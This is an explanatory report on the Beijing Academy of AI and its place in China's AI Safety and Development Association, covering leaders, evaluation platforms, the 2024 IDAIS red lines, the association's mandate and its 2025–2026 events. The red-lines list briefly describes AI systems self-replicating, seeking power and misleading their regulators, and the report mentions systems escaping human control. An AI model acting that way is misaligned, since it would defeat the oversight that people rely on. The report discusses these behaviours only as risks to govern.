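# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in the China AI Safety and Development Association

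## BAAI before 2025 and China's missing safety institute

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), or Zhiyuan Institute, is a state-backed non-profit research institute in Beijing. It develops AI models, publishes open-source software and runs one of China's main AI conferences. In February 2025, BAAI and seven other Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its representatives present as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to several years of manoeuvring by Chinese scientists and policy experts who worried about catastrophic risks, such as AI helping with mass-casualty weapons or humans losing control of a system. Some of BAAI's leaders shared that worry, and BAAI gave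 people who held it a place to meet, though it did much less safety research of its own.

### Money, work and leaders

BAAI is a non-profit founded in 2018, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) lists the Beijing municipal government and the national Ministry of Science and Technology as its funders, and includes BAAI among the research institutions that rely mainly or wholly on public funds.

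BAAI was an early developer of large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*, calls its Wudao project China's first such model. Several Wudao researchers have gone on to lead AI start-ups. At its June 2024 conference, from which Jiang was reporting, BAAI released a suite of open-source models and tools, which outsiders can download and adapt.

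BAAI's annual conference is as important here as its models. It is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the New Year television show watched across China, and it draws officials as well as scientists. In June 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening, and the programme focused particularly on AI risks and ethics, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Both the 2023 and 2024 conferences had a forum on AI safety. Foreign speakers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher.

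Three men have led the institute. Zhang Hongjiang, formerly chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, was its founding chairman. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was its president before becoming chairman. Wang Zhongyuan has run it day to day since at least 2024. Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum 2026 BAAI Conference the World’s Premier AI Summit* (2026) shows that Huang was still chairman and Wang still president in June 2026.

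Huang has the longest record on risk. In 2015 he wrote, on the whole hopefully, about a machine "superbrain" that might surpass the human brain. In 2021 he and six co-authors published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The paper traces the danger to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. Elmgren and Guest count it among the most detailed academic papers in Chinese to propose that very capable systems might escape human control. Logogram finds it meandering and in places confused, with "consciousness" meaning different things in different sections. Huang did not list his BAAI affiliation on the paper, so it is weak evidence about the institute.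 In 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4.

### What a safety institute does, and why China had none

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that works on the safety of advanced AI. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023 at the British government's Bletchley Park summit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Elmgren and Guest list three core functions of these early institutes, which are technical research, setting standards, and promoting cooperation at home and abroad. The research is mainly safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them. For example, the UK institute planned to test whether language models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. The British institute is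 now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

China took part in all this at first. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had spoken at BAAI's conference that June, led a delegation to Bletchley, and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. Chinese representatives also attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the statement in which other countries declared their ambition to build a network of institutes. China was not among the ten founding members of that network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

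Chinese experts were paying attention to the San Francisco meeting. In a preview, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), researchers at CISS, a Tsinghua University policy centre, expected it to set a new direction for global AI governance.

In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, an article from the week of the meeting, Elmgren and Guest offered several guesses about why China was missing. They suggested that Chinese bodies were competing over who would run AI safety, and that the lack of a fixed model for an institute gave them plenty to dispute. Beijing also has ambitions to lead in AI governance, and may not have wanted to appear to follow a British and American trend. Finally, its leaders could not be sure that a Western-led group would admit them, and it would have been embarrassing to build an institute on a Western model in order to join and then be turned away.

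These guesses mostly concern why China had no institute, which cannot fully explain its absence from San Francisco. Kenya and Australia had no institute either, yet both were invited, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. China was not invited, although the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had hinted in September that individual Chinese scientists might come. This suggests that the American hosts' choice played some part, and Elmgren and Guest mention reports that some US officials had opposed China's presence even at Bletchley. But this is outsiders' inference, and the actual reason, on the Chinese side or the American, remains unknown.

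### BAAI as a meeting place

China had no national AI safety institute, so foreign officials who wanted to discuss AI safety with the country had to choose among existing organisations. BAAI was a plausible choice because in 2019 it had brought together Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry body to produce the Beijing AI Principles. The principles called for continuous work on the "controllability" of AI systems and for research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence.

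Its most visible contribution came on 10–11 March 2024, with the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements on extreme risks. BAAI was the local partner, and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the US non-profit FAR.AI, was the host. The participants, who included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, spent the first day on technical and governance questions and ended it with an agreed text. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed five "red lines", things that no AI system should be able to do or should ever do:

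- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which covers building new systems of similar or greater ability;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
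- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

The fifth line protects the others, since a ban is of little use if a system can deceive its testers about its ability to break the ban. The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems would not cross the lines. They wanted both governments and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

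*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan and Zhang Hongjiang as signatories of the Beijing statement. Zhang had also signed the first statement, near Oxford in October 2023, and he and Wang signed the third, in Venice in September 2024. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting did not commit them to anything.

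The newsletter AI Safety in China, published by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, noted that the statement had no binding requirements, so the signatories from Zhipu AI and ByteDance were not committing their companies to any concrete measure. Nor did the statement commit BAAI, which also trains models. Zhang had signed a call for a third of research budgets to go to safety, but later that month he publicly called for at least 10 or 15%, citing the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction. AI Safety in China still judged this probably his strongest public statement on safety up to then.

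Singer and colleagues treat a safety panel at BAAI's June 2024 conference, three months after the Beijing meeting, as the first sign that China might set up its own AI safety institute (AISI). Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, sat on the panel with Chinese and Western participants. Several of the Chinese panellists responded to his comments by welcoming the idea of a Chinese AISI. Singer and colleagues do not name them, so there is no basis for crediting BAAI's leaders with the idea. In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, argued publicly for such an institute at another conference.

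### How BAAI compared with its peers

In October 2024 Elmgren and Guest published the fullest outside assessment of who in China was already doing an AISI's work. They searched English-language reporting, Chinese search engines and Chinese government documents for state-linked institutions that performed at least one of the three core functions. BAAI came out among the five most promising counterparts for foreign institutes. So did the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-funded research institute. (The other two were a standards committee and a policy institute at Tsinghua.)

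Elmgren and Guest credited BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory with some work on all three functions. But they recommended discussing only evaluations with CAICT and only international cooperation with BAAI. With the Shanghai laboratory, they recommended discussing technical research, evaluations and international cooperation.

The reservations about BAAI's technical work are easiest to see in FlagEval, its open-source platform for testing large models. FlagEval mostly measures how capable a model is, but it has a "safety and values" category. Some tests in that category would make sense to a British or American evaluator, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks or crimes, or discloses private information. Others are political, such as whether a model's output is "harmful to the national image". None of FlagEval's tests covered whether a model could cause harm autonomously or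 escape human control. This gap counts less against BAAI than it might seem to, because Elmgren and Guest knew of only one AISI, the British one, that was developing such tests.

CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory had more evaluation work to show than BAAI. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations. The safety part of its Fangsheng test platform, on which BAAI collaborated, contained 400,000 Chinese-language questions, with a category for "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. The Shanghai laboratory had published several safety benchmarks, including SALAD-Bench, which covers requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Its general evaluation platform, OpenCompass, had more than ten times as many stars as BAAI's FlagEval on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars are a crude measure of use.

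BAAI had contributed to at least three national standards. Two concerned large models, but Elmgren and Guest could not obtain the drafts, so they could not tell whether these dealt with safety at all. BAAI's chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, also chaired an international working group on evaluating language models at the IEEE, the engineers' association.

BAAI stood out for its international cooperation on safety. It had co-hosted an IDAIS meeting and twice brought foreign safety researchers to its conference, while Elmgren and Guest knew of no case in which the Shanghai laboratory had organised such cooperation, though it intended to do more abroad. Their survey rests on open sources, so it would miss unpublished work at BAAI. Still, Logogram similarly finds that BAAI has produced little safety research and has not invested as much in responding to risks as in development, although Huang has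 called for equal investment in the two.

### The bids of 2024

By then several groups were trying to become China's safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the IDAIS statements, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. Elmgren and Guest doubted that it was a real hub, because its website existed only in English and linked to its listed members' earlier work. In July two Shanghai bodies, one of them the governance research centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory, opened a Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory with the support of municipal agencies. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Zeng, followed in September. It shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the UK institute in October.

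In July the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the goal of an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", in a passage that also dealt with large threats to public safety. The decision did not mention an institute, but according to Singer and colleagues, some people took it as a sign that the top leadership might treat frontier AI safety as a priority. Over the following months, rumours of a national institute spread, and websites appeared that were supposedly those of such an institute. Someone, apparently a reader, posted a link to one of these sites below Elmgren and Guest's November article and remarked that the institute already existed.

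Zeng gave a better clue in a speech at the United Nations in September 2024. He showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly analogous to an AISI. That is a word-for-word translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA launched five months later, so the name already existed while the contest still looked open to outsiders.

BAAI led none of the bids that Elmgren and Guest describe. In November they had suggested that a Chinese institute, if one came, might be a consortium of existing bodies. The association that appeared alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 took that form, so BAAI did not need to win a bid to get a seat.

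## The association's members, mandate and structure

### The launch in Paris

The association had a website several days before its launch, and an official list of side events at the Paris summit called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (6 February 2025) describes an English-only site with many dead links and no named director.

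The launch followed on 11 February. The association hosted it, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organised it. The fullest account is the Tsinghua institute's own *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), which reports that more than 60 experts attended, with over 150 on-site registrations and more than 140,000 online viewers.

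The sources give the event different titles. The Tsinghua institute gives its theme first as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application" and then as "Advancements in AI Technology and Its Applications", probably two translations of the same Chinese phrase. Singer and colleagues give the title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which is nearly identical to the title of a document the association presented there.

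Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the meeting, introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Andrew Yao spoke about low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and about the need for cooperation. Other Chinese speakers covered draft AI legislation, technical standards, and uses of AI in farming and medicine. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, described five levels of artificial general intelligence, with consciousness as the highest, and called for security strategies for models, individuals and nations.

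Two foreign guests made the most pointed remarks on extreme risk. Max Tegmark, who had also been on the safety panel at BAAI's 2024 conference, wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as drugs and nuclear facilities do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, argued that preventing loss of control depends mostly on the few countries with the most advanced technology. He thought a global network of safety institutes would be key to this.

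The Tsinghua institute lists BAAI among the organisations represented, but presents none of the speakers it describes as BAAI's.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a policy centre at Tsinghua, became the association's main public advocate. She spoke at a Tony Blair Institute forum in Paris the day before the launch, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She then presented the association as equivalent to other countries' safety institutes in an opinion article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025).

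### The eight founders

The association's website named eight member institutions at the launch, and the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names the same eight as its founders:

- **Tsinghua University** has the best-connected people, including Yao, Xue and Fu.
- **Peking University** is another of China's leading universities, and the academic home of BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun.
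- **The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences** employs Zeng Yi, who has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI.
- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** tests models for dangerous capabilities and does technical safety research.
- **Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute** co-organised the launch.
- **CAICT**, the industry ministry's think tank, evaluates models, works on standards and collects Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments.
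- **The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)** does research for the government and provides support to industry bodies.
- **BAAI** has its model-testing platform, its annual conference and its contacts with foreign scientists through the IDAIS meetings.

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant, because it had played only a small role in international AI policy and has little connection to AI specifically. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues guess that it may provide the association with administrative support, as it seems to do for industry associations, or represent the development side of AI to balance the members who care most about safety.

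Zeng's Beijing institute and the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory are not members, though both had looked like contenders in 2024. Zeng himself takes part through the Institute of Automation.

BAAI is a founding member of the association, whose website names two BAAI leaders, Wang Zhongyuan and Zhang Hongjiang, as experts. DigiChina found ten experts listed on the site in February 2025 but no description of their roles, so it is unclear from the title what Wang and Zhang do.

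The association is centred on Tsinghua, which supplies its postal address and telephone number. Singer and two colleagues profile four people who played notable roles in building it, and none is from BAAI. Their later AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), names seven leading figures, and none of them is from BAAI either. They may have missed work behind the scenes, but this evidence suggests that BAAI joined a project led by people at Tsinghua.

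### The mandate and the six proposals

On its website, the association described its job as speaking for China in "dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions" abroad. At the launch, Xue said it would also help implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles China published in October 2023. Neither statement mentions testing models or supervising Chinese developers.

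The document from the launch is more ambitious. Singer and colleagues reproduce its text in English and Chinese. It opens by observing that other countries have set up safety institutes to speed up evaluation, research and standard-setting, and then makes six proposals:

1. **A global framework.** The United Nations would be the central platform for consultation, while safety institutes would lead discussions of common risks and share good practice. The international community should keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
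2. **Misuse.** Countries should work together against disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion. They should also prevent terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from using AI.
3. **Severe risks.** Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Countries should invest more in safety research.
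4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments should share more information about safety standards, regulation and research, and standards organisations should work together.
5. **Technical safeguards.** Governments should make AI safer and more controllable. Among other things, this means creating international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess global risks.
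6. **Capacity-building.** Countries that lead in AI should help others to govern it, for example with infrastructure and platforms for safety testing.

The fifth and sixth proposals, and the third's call for more investment, are requests to governments. Elsewhere, the English text often uses "we" as its subject. Read literally, it commits the association to helping build the global framework, supporting joint action against misuse, bringing scientists and governments together on red lines, and strengthening information sharing. The document sets no dates or budget for these commitments and assigns no tasks to individual members, so BAAI took on no specific duty under it.

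The Chinese text reads even less like a list of commitments, because all six proposals follow a single opening phrase, "we propose", and most of their sentences have no subject of their own. The third proposal also differs in substance. In Chinese, the proposal is for early warning about systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The English version goes further because it also mentions thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which somebody is supposed to act.

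Both versions are much vaguer than the IDAIS statement that three of BAAI's leaders had signed in Beijing eleven months earlier. The association's document endorses red lines and more spending on safety, but specifies neither the red lines nor the amount. It does mention existential risk, which not every safety institute was doing by 2025.

The association's stated aims have since widened. In July 2026 the Institute for AI International Governance wrote that the association would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", promote safety standards and facilitate international dialogue. These aims are close to the three core functions of the early British and American institutes. However, advancing research on evaluation could mean only bringing together people who do it, without the association testing models itself.

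### What the name means

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts "safety" before "development", omits "research" and uses "association" instead of "network".

The word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security and appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina considers "safety" clearly the intended meaning in the context of safety institutes and summits, but a Chinese reader may also think of other meanings. CAICT, for instance, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present field of AI safety had taken shape. The word's two meanings also explain why the association could write "AI security research institutions" when it meant other countries' safety institutes.

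"Development" is in the name because balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, and Chinese AI regulation calls for equal emphasis on the two. The English name puts safety first, and Singer and colleagues suggest that the association may want to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus at home. That is plausible, but the English usage was too inconsistent at first to prove a careful plan, since the Tsinghua institute's report on the launch used both orders in English.

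The word "Association" was not settled either. Fu called the body a "Network" in her article. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### A coalition and an institute compared

The UK's institute began as a new organisation inside government, with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues found no sign in June 2025 that the Chinese association had any staff, research teams or budget of its own, and in October they reported the same about its staff and budget. In Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a participant in the Paris side events described the association as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and doubted that it was a concrete organisation.

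Some of this still held in mid-2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned US-China AI dialogue, states that the association does not test or evaluate models, though several of its members do. But the briefing cites the 2025 work of Singer and colleagues on this point, so it is not fully independent confirmation. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide also from mid-2026, Sheehan concludes that the association is not really equivalent to the British or American institute in design or mandate, and that it is unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members. Neither he nor Asia Society reports a budget or staff, and the association's July 2026 description of itself mentions none. The association may have acquired a small office without announcing it, but there is no evidence that it has become an institute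 like Britain's.

The association's form is less unusual than a comparison with Britain suggests, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, just before the Chinese launch, so a network was by then a familiar way to set up an AISI.

Singer and colleagues point out that neither France nor India discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control when announcing its institute. The Chinese association included catastrophic and existential risks in its launch document, which makes it closer in outlook to the first British and American institutes, though it has much less capacity to act on those risks.

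### Evidence of government backing

The association has some form of official support but is not formally part of the Chinese government. Early evidence of this support came from people close to the association. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and the Institute for AI International Governance wrote much the same after the launch. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called it "semi-governmental".

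In July 2025, an official confirmed that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was speaking at a session that the association had organised in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* identifies this as the first public confirmation by an official.

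The association's sponsor may be Huo's employer, the NDRC. Singer and colleagues had already raised this possibility, and Sheehan writes, without naming his sources, that he and others "were told that it is under the NDRC". If those sources are right, the association answers to the agency that, by Sheehan's account, has coordinated AI policy across the ministries since ChatGPT appeared, rather than to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI and runs the compulsory testing of models. Sponsorship by the NDRC would suit a body for policy and dialogue better than one meant to police developers.

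### Why a coalition

Sheehan also gives the most specific account of how China arrived at this design. He writes that in 2024 foreign contacts told China it would need a safety institute to be considered for an invitation to the network's first meeting in San Francisco. Leading Chinese experts then pressed the government to create one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that different parts of it were competing to control the institute. It eventually settled on an association of existing organisations. Sheehan relies on what people told him, but his account fits the rival bids that outsiders could see at the time.

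On this account, the coalition was a compromise, which AI Frontiers calls "political pragmatism". A single institute would have required the government to choose one of several organisations with overlapping claims. With a network, it could give them all a platform while each continued its own work.

A less flattering interpretation is that China wanted a representative abroad but not a new regulator at home. The association can discuss catastrophic risk with foreign institutes without imposing any safety requirements on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the government's support probably stems mainly from its wish to take part in global discussions. When the Communist Party called in 2024 for an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", many observers expected an institute that would test models. Singer and colleagues later judged that they got an engagement platform instead.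 Geopolitechs suggests that the government either had not made up its mind about AI safety or preferred to leave things as they were.

These explanations are compatible, and Singer and colleagues accept both. The compromise explains the association's form, but the wish for representation better explains its narrow mandate, because Beijing could have given a coalition money and a duty to test models. The clearest sign of change would be a real domestic role for the association, such as regularly evaluating Chinese models under its own name.

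Even the association's role as China's representative has looked insecure. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace the association as China's main body for AI safety governance. In July 2026, however, the association was still presenting itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes.

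The loose structure may also leave foreign governments unsure whom to approach for technical work. Sheehan recommends that American officials discuss mandatory testing with the Cyberspace Administration and its subordinate bodies. Asia Society thinks the US-China dialogue could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of the association's members, and would welcome that. BAAI would be an awkward choice for such a group because it is under US trade restrictions.

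## What the association has done, and BAAI's visible part in it

### The Shanghai plenary of July 2025

The association held its first major public event after the Paris launch five months later, on 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). WAIC takes place in Shanghai each July with strong backing from the Chinese government. It has more than a hundred small forums but only a few main sessions. The association organised one of the main sessions, a three-hour plenary on development and safety. According to Concordia AI, it was the first main session at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety.

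Two officials spoke first. Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, wanted countries to coordinate their responses to AI risk. Huo Fupeng, the planning agency official who confirmed the government's support for the association, also called for international work on frontier safety research and standards. He praised Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in proportion to capability.

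Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and the computer architect David Patterson took part, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the heads of two other members, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT and Zhang Li of CCID. Concordia AI was most interested in Yu's warning that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Foreign researchers had said the same for years, but Yu's warning may have more practical weight because of CAICT's role in testing and standards.

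Concordia AI names nobody from BAAI among the notable participants. More than twenty experts attended, so someone from BAAI may have sat on a panel, but its leaders were not as prominent as CAICT's and CCID's.

The association also hosted several panels during the conference. AI Frontiers reports that they were well attended and covered topics such as the systemic risks of AI agents and technical verification, or ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement. These ideas were probably new to much of the audience.

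### The safety commitments

The plenary's most concrete result was a set of voluntary pledges for AI companies, though the association did not start these pledges. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but few Chinese companies did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and that those that didn't sign were not necessarily uninterested. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat.

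The revised commitments came out at the plenary as CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five stayed the same. Under these, companies are to put someone in charge of safety, test models before releasing them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do.

The sixth commitment originally concerned research on frontier safety, and mentioned agents and embodied AI (such as robots). The new version drops both examples. It adds that companies will prevent risks "in frontier fields", assess how people might abuse their systems, and guard against abuse in "high-risk scenarios". It does not define these terms or mention the weapons that Yu warned about the same afternoon.

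The seventh commitment is new and is the closest to the association's own purpose. Companies promise to join global dialogues on safety and to share what they have learned about identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise to improve public understanding of AI and help narrow the gap between those who benefit from it and those who do not.

AI Frontiers considers the December 2024 pledges a close match for the Seoul ones. They cover many of the same topics but lack an important commitment on dangerous models. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the Seoul signatories agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The Chinese framework only calls for "realistic" risk baselines and does not oblige companies to hold back a dangerous model. Its commitment on testing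 is mostly about whether models are safe and reliable in fields like healthcare, finance and law, rather than whether they have dangerous capabilities.

CAICT led the release, together with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CCID and unnamed "others", who may have included BAAI. The framework's preamble describes it as an initiative of the association's "members", who formally include BAAI, but assigns CAICT to promote it.

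It is less clear which companies support the revised version. Concordia AI counts five new signatories on a website run by CAICT and the industry alliance: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. Adding them to the original 17 gives 22, but AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was "conspicuously absent from the second round".

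Both can be right if the website lists everyone who has signed since December 2024, while AI Frontiers is referring to companies that endorsed the new text. But CAICT's published version of the framework has no company signatures, so there may not have been a second signing for DeepSeek to miss. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it has lost interest in the pledges.

Companies have disclosed little about how they keep these promises. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025 and summarises 43 common practices on its website. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail on any individual company. There is also little reason to assume that companies comply. AI Frontiers reported that by October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

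CAICT has said it will use testing as well as disclosure to put the framework into practice. In its July 2025 tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in June and July 2026. But it has anonymised most of its reported results, so outsiders can rarely use them to check whether a given company is keeping its commitments.

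### Smaller meetings in 2026

The association launched at the Paris AI summit "with significant visibility", according to IAPS. China kept a lower profile at the next global summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, with a smaller delegation and fewer announcements. One reason may be that the summit clashed with Chinese New Year.

People from at least one of the association's members did attend. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) supplied the Chinese expert for one of the summit's working groups. It also sent a researcher, who went to a side event on the science of frontier AI safety. I-AIIG's (2026) report on the summit mentions neither the association nor BAAI. NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* reported beforehand that three scholars from CCID were also due to take part.

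On 6 March, unnamed experts from the association joined a meeting with the Safe AI Forum, BAAI's partner in the 2024 red-lines meeting. According to I-AIIG (2026), the visitors presented research on how countries might design an international agreement on extreme AI risks and verify that others comply. Tsinghua hosted this time, and its account does not mention BAAI.

The association's main event of 2026 was a closed-door meeting on the evening of 18 July, during WAIC. It covered frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, and its co-hosts included three parts of Tsinghua. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the UK, the US, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

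Yao opened the meeting by describing Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The Institute for AI International Governance does not explain "cognitive erosion", which presumably means people thinking less for themselves. Xue then spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale for rating how well developed safety capabilities are.

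Participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards and what role AI safety institutes should play. The organisers published no conclusions or agreement. The title mentioned critical infrastructure, but the organisers' account of the talks contains nothing specific about it. BAAI appears only in the account's closing paragraph, as one of the association's eight founders.

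This appears to be the association's latest publicised activity, although smaller meetings in the autumn could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Dealings with foreign institutes

DigiChina saw the association's launch as an attempt to be included in discussions with foreign safety institutes. There is no public sign that the association has since joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, signed an agreement with a foreign institute or run a joint test with one. Governments usually announce such things, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that none has happened, though it does not rule out informal technical contact.

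US officials have been reluctant too. In mid-2026 Asia Society found that they, including those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. The British and American delegates at the July meeting are a modest counterexample, but the organisers did not identify any of them as staff of a safety institute.

Some cooperation happens without the association. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, when it tested models for frontier risks in 2025. Anyone can download Inspect, so the laboratory needed no agreement with the institute.

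Unofficial diplomacy on AI also takes place outside the association. In February 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held the fourteenth round of their dialogue on AI and security. More than 40 people met in Munich to clarify terms related to "loss of control" and to discuss misuse by non-state actors (CISS, 2026). Tsinghua already had a partner and an established format for discussing these subjects, on which the association might be expected to lead.

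### The US–China talks

The association's biggest opportunity came in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

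Asia Society thought the dialogue would need technical advice from the association on the Chinese side and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on the American side. But it warned that designating formal counterparts could be harder because the association is a network and the Center is a government agency. None of the association's leading experts has authority to negotiate for China.

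Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a briefing by China's commerce ministry, reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither announcement mentions the association or names participants from any technical body, but both are short, so the association's experts could have advised the Chinese side in private. Still, the setting suggests that trade officials were in charge.

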